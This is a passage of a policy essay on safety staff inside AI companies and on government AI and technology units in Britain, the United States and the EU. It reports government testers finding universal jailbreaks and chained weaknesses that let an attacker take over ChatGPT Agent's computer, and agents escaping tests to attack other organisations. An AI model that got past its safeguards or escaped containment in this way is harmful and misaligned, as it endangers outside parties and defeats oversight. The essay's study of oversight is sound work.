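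Some companies act mainly to satisfy regulators, the public or poorly informed employees. Suppose a company will accept two weeks of delay. Specialists free to choose would spend that time on the most dangerous fault, while managers trying to calm the public might spend it on whichever fault had been in the news, even if it was trivial. Shlegeris warns that pressure from these groups can produce safety measures that are mostly for show, much like Meyer and Rowan's decoupling.

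He suggests that campaigners facing such a company should consider how easily people can understand a demand, who will support it and whether anyone can verify that the company has complied. The ten need almost the opposite, because they survive by being unobtrusive, and outsiders cannot easily demand or verify a measure they have never noticed. Gujarat's dirtiest factories cut their pollution under threat of closure, and that threat depended on readings the regulator could trust. A private safeguard that managers could remove without telling anyone would put no similar pressure on an AI company.

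### Staying, leaving and threatening to leave

Shlegeris usually advises people not to leave a company that has very few safety staff, though he says it depends on their skills. He makes an exception for Anthropic, where so many people would try to introduce safeguards that one more would add less. He has spoken to many people who left AI companies over a lack of caution. He said most of them found the work very unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere, and did not leave mainly to protest.

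Some commenters thought the departures were evidence against Shlegeris. The people who left knew the companies from the inside and had concluded that they could do little there. This is reasonable evidence about the jobs they left, but colleagues who had more success had less reason to leave.

*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more general case against joining. It argues that one extra researcher will not substantially improve the odds of making AI safe, and that a confidentiality agreement may prevent anyone from taking a useful discovery to another company. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, is more favourable to jobs in safety, governance and security. It says some of these jobs can reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it. The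 guide advises against most other jobs at these companies unless the applicant greatly trusts the company's leaders, and it tells staff to keep enough money and enough friends outside the company to be able to quit.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, an independent evaluator. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes a dilemma that many former colleagues feel. If their companies stop, less conscientious people may take their place, but if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Benton doubts that politicians will restrain AI companies while outsiders cannot see what the companies are doing. Moving to METR makes an evaluator independent of the company, but outside evaluators rely on insiders, so someone who leaves may achieve more if others stay.

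Employees can also bargain by threatening to leave. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that staff should object loudly and sometimes resign publicly, because companies fear losing the talent they need. Redwood Research also treats a threat to quit as a way to win concessions. But Shlegeris's original ten have little leverage, because their company barely tolerates them. The engineers who build its best-selling products would have more.

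OpenAI's staff showed how powerful such a threat could be in November 2023, when they threatened to leave and the board's attempt to remove Sam Altman failed. But they used their influence to defeat the body that was supposed to check the chief executive, so staff influence does not necessarily improve oversight. The ten would have to persuade many valued colleagues to share their concerns. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that elite researchers were leading a rebellion at OpenAI and Anthropic by October 2026, which suggests that such worries can spread beyond a small group.

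### Whether safety staff make a careless company look trustworthy

Another objection is that respected safety staff reassure outsiders and so help a company avoid closer scrutiny. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who moved from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025, acknowledges this risk in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* and tries to reduce it by explaining how far he endorses the company. He writes that technology like Anthropic's has at least a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk.

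Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. He also argues that a safety job can be justified at a company that does more harm than good, if the employee's own work does good. He agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for public writing about his work there. He acknowledges that social pressure, pay and shares in the company could still affect what he says or believes. One commenter replied that his essay read like a case against taking the job, and that he could have worked for an international treaty to restrain all the companies.

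Carlsmith's explanation can correct the impression only among people who come across it, so someone who hears only that a well-known critic has joined Anthropic may still be reassured. The ten employees in Shlegeris's scenario might lend their company less credibility than Carlsmith lends Anthropic, since outsiders may never learn their names. But companies can also advertise the size of their safety staff, as Facebook did when it defended its election record.

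That example shows a company using its staff to reassure the public, but not whether the public believed it or asked for fewer checks as a result. Researchers could test this by giving officials or investors the same description of a company's safety record, telling a random half that the company also has a respected safety team, and asking everyone what outside checks they would require. If those told about the team asked for fewer, this would be a kind of displacement that would not show up in a count of the company's internal checks.

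A company may also use its reputation for purposes that its safety staff oppose. Wiblin reports that Anthropic, which presents itself as the careful company, privately circulated a draft federal law that would have made it very hard to halt a dangerous AI project. Only the commerce secretary could have requested an order to stop training, a single court in Washington would have heard the request, and each order would have expired after 45 days. Wiblin thinks the secrecy made it hard for employees to object. After outsiders criticised the draft, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that restricted state laws. Wiblin urged Anthropic's staff to keep up the pressure because, from what the company had said so far, states would still be unable to halt the training or release of a model.

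## Specialist technology and AI units inside governments

Governments set up small teams of technology experts well before they needed anyone to test AI models. In the United States the immediate cause was HealthCare.gov, a website for buying health insurance that opened on 1 October 2013 and barely worked. Officials recorded six enrolments on the first day.

### The rescue of HealthCare.gov

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2014 that the agency responsible had begun the project without effective planning or oversight. Between September 2011 and February 2014, the agency's commitments for the main part of the site rose from $56 million to more than $209 million. Its officials noticed serious problems with the main contractor's work but took only limited steps to hold the company to account.

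The White House sent in Jeffrey Zients, a former budget official, and a small group of engineers that included Mikey Dickerson of Google to repair HealthCare.gov. They measured where the site was failing, ranked the faults and met the contractors every day to make sure someone was fixing them. By December the site could serve 50,000 people at once. About eight million people had chosen a plan by the end of the first enrolment season, some of them through sites run by the states.

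Like the specialists on a stroke unit, the engineers could direct the people doing the work. But the agency also appointed a new lead contractor and bought more computing capacity that autumn, so nobody can say how much of the recovery was due to the engineers.

The agency itself improved somewhat. GAO found in 2015 that the agency had increased the site's capacity and tightened some of its checks, but still did not consistently follow good practice in testing and oversight. Both findings concern a project that had just embarrassed the president, so they are weak evidence about whether the agency ran its other projects any better.

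### The US Digital Service and 18F

In 2014 the government made such help permanent. The US Digital Service, led by Dickerson, worked from the White House on projects that mattered to the president. Another unit, 18F, was part of the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, and charged those agencies for its time.

GAO reviewed both units in 2016. The agencies it surveyed rated their satisfaction with 18F at 4.38 out of 5 on average, and with the Digital Service at 4.67. The agencies had mostly asked for the help, so the scores don't cover those that did not want it. By August 2015, 18F had helped with 32 projects and the Digital Service with 13, a tiny part of what the government was building. GAO also found that neither unit was fully measuring its results, and that the White House had not made clear how digital teams inside agencies should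 work with the agencies' technology chiefs.

Charging clients for its time gave 18F a reason to please them, the same weakness that Gujarat's factory auditors had. The fees also did not cover the unit's costs. GSA's inspector general found in 2016 that 18F had lost more than $31 million since its launch.

On 20 January 2025 President Trump renamed the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service and made it the base for Elon Musk's campaign to cut the government. His order required agencies to give the service full access to their unclassified records. In February, 21 of the service's staff resigned together, saying they would not use their skills to damage public services. The General Services Administration closed 18F on 1 March, calling its work non-critical.

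18F lost its political protection and disappeared, like many of the agencies in the case studies. The Digital Service gained far wider reach across departments than before and used it for a different purpose. A government that gives a specialist unit access to every department's systems has to consider what a later government might do with that access.

### Britain's Government Digital Service

Britain's Government Digital Service, founded in 2011, could stop a bad contract before anyone signed it, because departments needed central approval for large spending on technology. The American units lacked this power. The National Audit Office reported in 2017 that, by the unit's own estimate, the controls had saved £1.3 billion over five years. The unit also replaced hundreds of government websites with one, GOV.UK.

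The NAO's report was less encouraging about the departments' work. Many of their new online services still relied on old computer systems, and the unit had struggled to settle on a role after its early successes. By then Francis Maude, the minister who had backed the unit, had left office.

Departments could also decline to use what the unit built. The unit had developed Verify, a way for people to prove their identity online, and expected it to have 25 million users by 2020. The NAO found in 2019 that Verify had 3.6 million users and that 19 government services used it, instead of the planned 46. The unit's control over spending let it block departments' purchases but gave it much less influence over what they adopted.

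Ten years after the unit was founded, an NAO report found that digital specialists across government often struggled to get attention and support from senior decision-makers. A second NAO report, in 2023, put digital professionals at 4 percent of the civil service, compared with 8 to 12 percent of staff in industry. The NAO had no comparison group, so departments might have had even fewer digital professionals without the unit. But the figures show that the large transformation its founders hoped for did not happen.

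### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), which Britain set up in November 2023, tests the most advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. AISI had around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The institute can pay more than the civil service normally does and can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. Its recruits include Geoffrey Irving from DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI.

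AISI has also been well funded. Mint's *AI oversight* reports that the government gave it £240 million in 2025 and that its annual budget is about £66 million, making it the best-funded body of its kind. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that ministers promised another £120 million in October 2026.

AISI needs AI companies' consent to see their models. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that some developers had not given the institute access before release (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). Access then improved. In 2025 the AI minister told Parliament in a written answer that the institute had tested more than 30 models (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*).

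In September 2026 the institute's access became uncertain again, this time because the White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. AISI wrote that Anthropic had given nobody outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that by mid-October the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The minister did not list all of them, and he conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology must be realistic about how permanent any arrangement is.

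The companies' own accounts are the best evidence that they act on AISI's findings. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes more than a dozen reports from the institute on ways round the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, some of which led to engineering fixes. In a similar post that month, Anthropic said government testers had found a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules. The company redesigned part of its safeguards instead of blocking only that method.

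In each of these cases, a finding was followed by a change, which is not publicly documented for most safety teams inside the companies. However, the companies chose which cases to publish, and both wanted to appear cooperative. None of the fixes is known to have delayed a launch. The developers also had their own reasons to correct these faults, since weak safeguards embarrass a company when customers find them.

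Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, but that count does not show how many the companies fixed. AISI's own trends report comes closer to measuring results. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance* reports that the institute's testers went from needing minutes to needing hours to find a universal jailbreak, although they could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried. AISI's share of this progress is unknown because companies also have their own testers and had commercial reasons to improve.

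### Proposals to give Britain legal powers

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs, calls AISI's work invaluable but points out that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or hear about an incident. It also does not oblige a company to act when AISI thinks a model is more dangerous than the company does. The lack of power in these disagreements matters most, because a company that agrees with a finding will often act on it without being forced.

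An earlier government had planned to fill part of the gap with a bill that would have made companies' voluntary promises binding and moved AISI further from ministers' control, according to press reports cited in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right*. The bill had not appeared as of September 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. In October the government instead proposed an addition to a cybersecurity bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that the addition would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

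MPs on a House of Commons select committee want a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause risky training and prohibit a model's release. AISI would supply technical evidence, the regulator would enforce the rules, and ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

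AISI might find it easier to keep developers' trust if it is separate from the regulator. Developers now show its testers unreleased models and details of their safeguards, and they might show less to a body that could punish them, as subordinates do in Aghion and Tirole's model. But developers would know that AISI passed its evidence to the regulator, so the separation might reassure them very little unless the regulator could also demand the information itself.

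A British law would still have to work on companies whose most advanced models are mostly in the United States. Britain could fine a company or keep it out of the British market, but the company might prefer to delay its British launch, or the American government might forbid it to comply. A legal right to inspect would have been of limited use in September if the White House's request had been an order.

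AISI receives less scrutiny than its importance might warrant. In a letter of 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that it had asked in July to meet the institute, waited almost two months for a reply, and was then offered a date when MPs were unavailable. A scheduling dispute is weak evidence of a more serious problem, but Parliament has few other ways to find out what AISI told the companies and what it left out.

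### The American centre

AISI's American counterpart began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. It later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It sits in the Commerce Department and has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, describes problems at the centre, a small government division. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has been acting director since. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI models. Two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally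 to a White House office.

Critics fear that the White House will soften the centre's findings to suit AI companies or the president. Others think being closer to the president could bring it money and prominence. Both could happen, since the White House could increase the centre's budget and still decide which of its findings the public sees. The critics' case would be weaker if the centre resumed publishing and some of its reports were awkward for the administration.

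CAISI has considerable access to developers' models. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers measure what a model can do without those restrictions. It could also test in classified settings.

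Companies give the centre access voluntarily, and it has no power to stop a release. It says it drives "voluntary product improvements", and at least one example is well documented. In 2025 its testers found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could combine to take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI's engineers had at first thought the product's other protections made the weaknesses harmless. The company fixed both weaknesses within one business day of receiving the report.

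This case is more informative than most because OpenAI had examined the same weaknesses and misjudged them. The testers found something its staff had missed, and OpenAI changed its product. The repair was also cheap, and a real attack would have badly hurt the company.

The American government has stronger powers. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports that the government used export restrictions to stop Anthropic's Mythos model because of concern about the model's hacking abilities. It is unclear whether the centre's tests contributed to that decision. If they did, a unit with no legal power helped a department with legal power to block a model, much as AISI would under the British MPs' plan.

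Congress may make the centre more secure by writing it into law. A bill to do so passed the House science committee in June, Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* says the vote was unanimous and the bill provides $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment to that effect because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the committee that the experts it needs could easily earn more elsewhere, and suggested recruiting them for temporary "tours of duty".

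### The EU's AI Office and its new powers

The European Union has given its specialist AI unit the strongest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose AI models, test the models, order corrections and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission may also interview a company's staff and bar its products from the European market.

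The European Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall an AI model, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian report based on Politico's. But companies do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so unless officials act quickly, they will be dealing with one that people are already using.

The table compares the three bodies. The EU figures for staff concern the AI Office's safety unit, which supervises the most capable models.

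| | Britain | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 250 in 2025, about 90 of them technical | Small division with an acting director | About 40, in an office of more than 140 |
| Budget | About £66 million a year, with another £120 million promised | $10 million a year | €46.5 million for the whole office |
| Pay | Above normal civil service rates | Well below what experts can earn in industry | Fixed scales, with advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 |
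| Access to models | By agreement | By agreement | By law since August 2026 |
| Power to block a model | None | None of its own | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it |

### Whether 40 people can enforce the law

Counts of the safety unit's staff differ slightly. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives 36 and tportal gives 37. The Commission told a member of the European Parliament that the total was more than 40, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. AP wrote that the AI Office was gaining 38 additional people, but these were probably the unit's existing staff, because the *New York Times* still counted only about 40 in late September, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

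Recruitment at the European Commission's AI office has been slow. The office can hire only EU citizens and is under pressure to balance nationalities, and some applicants take other jobs while waiting months for an answer. Technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than a million dollars a year. Transformer found that at least two of the office's staff had moved to AISI in 2025. The safety unit had no permanent head until the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). Delescluse has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience of telecoms policy, but had not worked on AI safety before his appointment.

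One researcher quoted by Dagens PS thought the unit would need more than 150 people. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had earlier called for at least 200 across the safety and compliance units. Neither figure comes from a published estimate of how long the work takes. The unit can get help from the EU's cybersecurity agency and a panel of independent scientists, but the office that supervised Boeing's inspectors was about the same size and missed important information.

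A small staff can still change companies' behaviour if the possible fine is large enough. Suppose an AI company with a turnover of €20 billion could save €50 million by skipping a safety test. The maximum fine would be €600 million, so the company would expect to lose money by skipping the test if it thought its chance of being caught and fined that much was above one in 12. If the Commission usually imposed a tenth of the maximum, the chance would have to be above five in six. Because the Commission has only 40 people to catch offenders, the size of its early fines will strongly affect whether companies comply.

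Researchers and campaigners made roughly this argument when they wrote to the Commission before the powers took effect. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes one of them, Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI, who expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. A Commission official spoke instead of "constructive dialogue". Trump had just threatened the EU over a fine on Google, so officials may hesitate for reasons unrelated to staff numbers.

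### The expected investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office first used its powers within a month of gaining them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. The office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. In separate requests, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. A company can be fined for a misleading answer, and the office can test the model itself if the answers are not enough.

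In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. It plans to open formal proceedings against both in December or perhaps January, according to people quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. In public, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

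The companies may be able to argue that the law does not apply, since it generally exempts research and testing before release. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules do not cover a model while it stays inside the test, but do once it gets out and affects the European market. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the escapes could also count as a failure to assess risk properly.

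Under the official's interpretation, the AI Office could punish an escape but would have trouble preventing one, because it could not enforce the rules during the test itself, only once the harm began. The threat of punishment might still lead companies to contain their tests better, but they would have to decide for themselves how much containment was enough. The regulator proposed by the British MPs could intervene earlier, during training and testing.

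European critics disagree about what the office should focus on. Voss told Politico that enforcement was below the level he wanted. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned the Commission not to devote all its resources to hacking and loss of control just because they were in the news, since the law also covers other risks. The safety unit has about 40 people, so it will not be able to cover everything.

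### Government evaluators inside AI companies

In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would allow closer inspection by placing government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The bill is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Two other proposals, Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. None of the three was law in early December.

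Evaluators who worked inside a company could hear about a risky project before it became a finished model. AISI and the AI Office cannot count on such early notice. The government would pay the evaluators, so their careers would not depend on the company, unlike those of Boeing's representatives.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York used the same arrangement, stationing examiners at the largest banks for years before the 2008 crisis. In 2009 it asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what had gone wrong. He interviewed the New York Fed's staff and found a culture of deference to the banks and a reluctance to speak up. People who spend every day in a company come to depend on its staff for information and may hope for a job there. Moving evaluators between companies every year or two would reduce both problems, but some of what they had learned would be lost.

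The government would also need the money to employ these evaluators. If each cost $300,000 a year, placing ten at each of five companies would cost $15 million, 1.5 times the American centre's budget. Obernolte's $100 million would easily cover this, but the $20 million in the present bill would leave only $5 million for testing.

### Has the rest of government become more skilled?

Ministers say that AISI does more than test models, and Computer Weekly quotes Narayan's claim that it is "building scientific capability inside government". The institute has brought capable people into the civil service. Since it hired many of them from companies and universities, it should have done less harm to other departments than the aid projects did when they took officials from weak ministries.

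But placing experts in one unit does not make the rest of government more skilled. The Tony Blair Institute found that many British regulators lacked technical knowledge of AI, and Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, said that the government had promised to help them build it. Narayan's answer also described AISI's own role as providing evidence for decisions, which is closer to supplying a missing skill than to teaching it. One member of AISI's staff, Leung, did take expertise elsewhere by becoming an adviser on AI to Keir Starmer, then prime minister. This is a small example of what Roll calls the seed effect.

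In ANI's *Build machines that serve us*, the British government reports that two of its pilots used advanced AI to find and deal with more than a thousand security weaknesses, and that a central monitoring service cut the time departments needed to fix a known weakness from 50 days to eight. Narayan did not credit AISI with either result. The monitoring service resembles the Digital Service's best work, since a central team watched every department's systems and told each one what to repair. If the service closed, the repair time would show whether departments had learned to look for weaknesses themselves.

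The American centre has tried to pass on its methods. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* describes a March 2026 agreement under which the centre gives GSA testing tools and helps write checklists for other agencies. The centre also convenes a group of experts from across government who take part in its evaluations. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October Scale AI published a test of models' chemistry knowledge, made in partnership with the centre to help agencies judge how risky a model is.

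A checklist can improve an agency's decisions without making its staff any more expert, and for routine purchases that may be enough. It is less useful when a model behaves in a way the checklist does not cover. GSA could test whether agencies can handle such cases by asking them to assess a model with planted faults, including a few that no checklist mentions.
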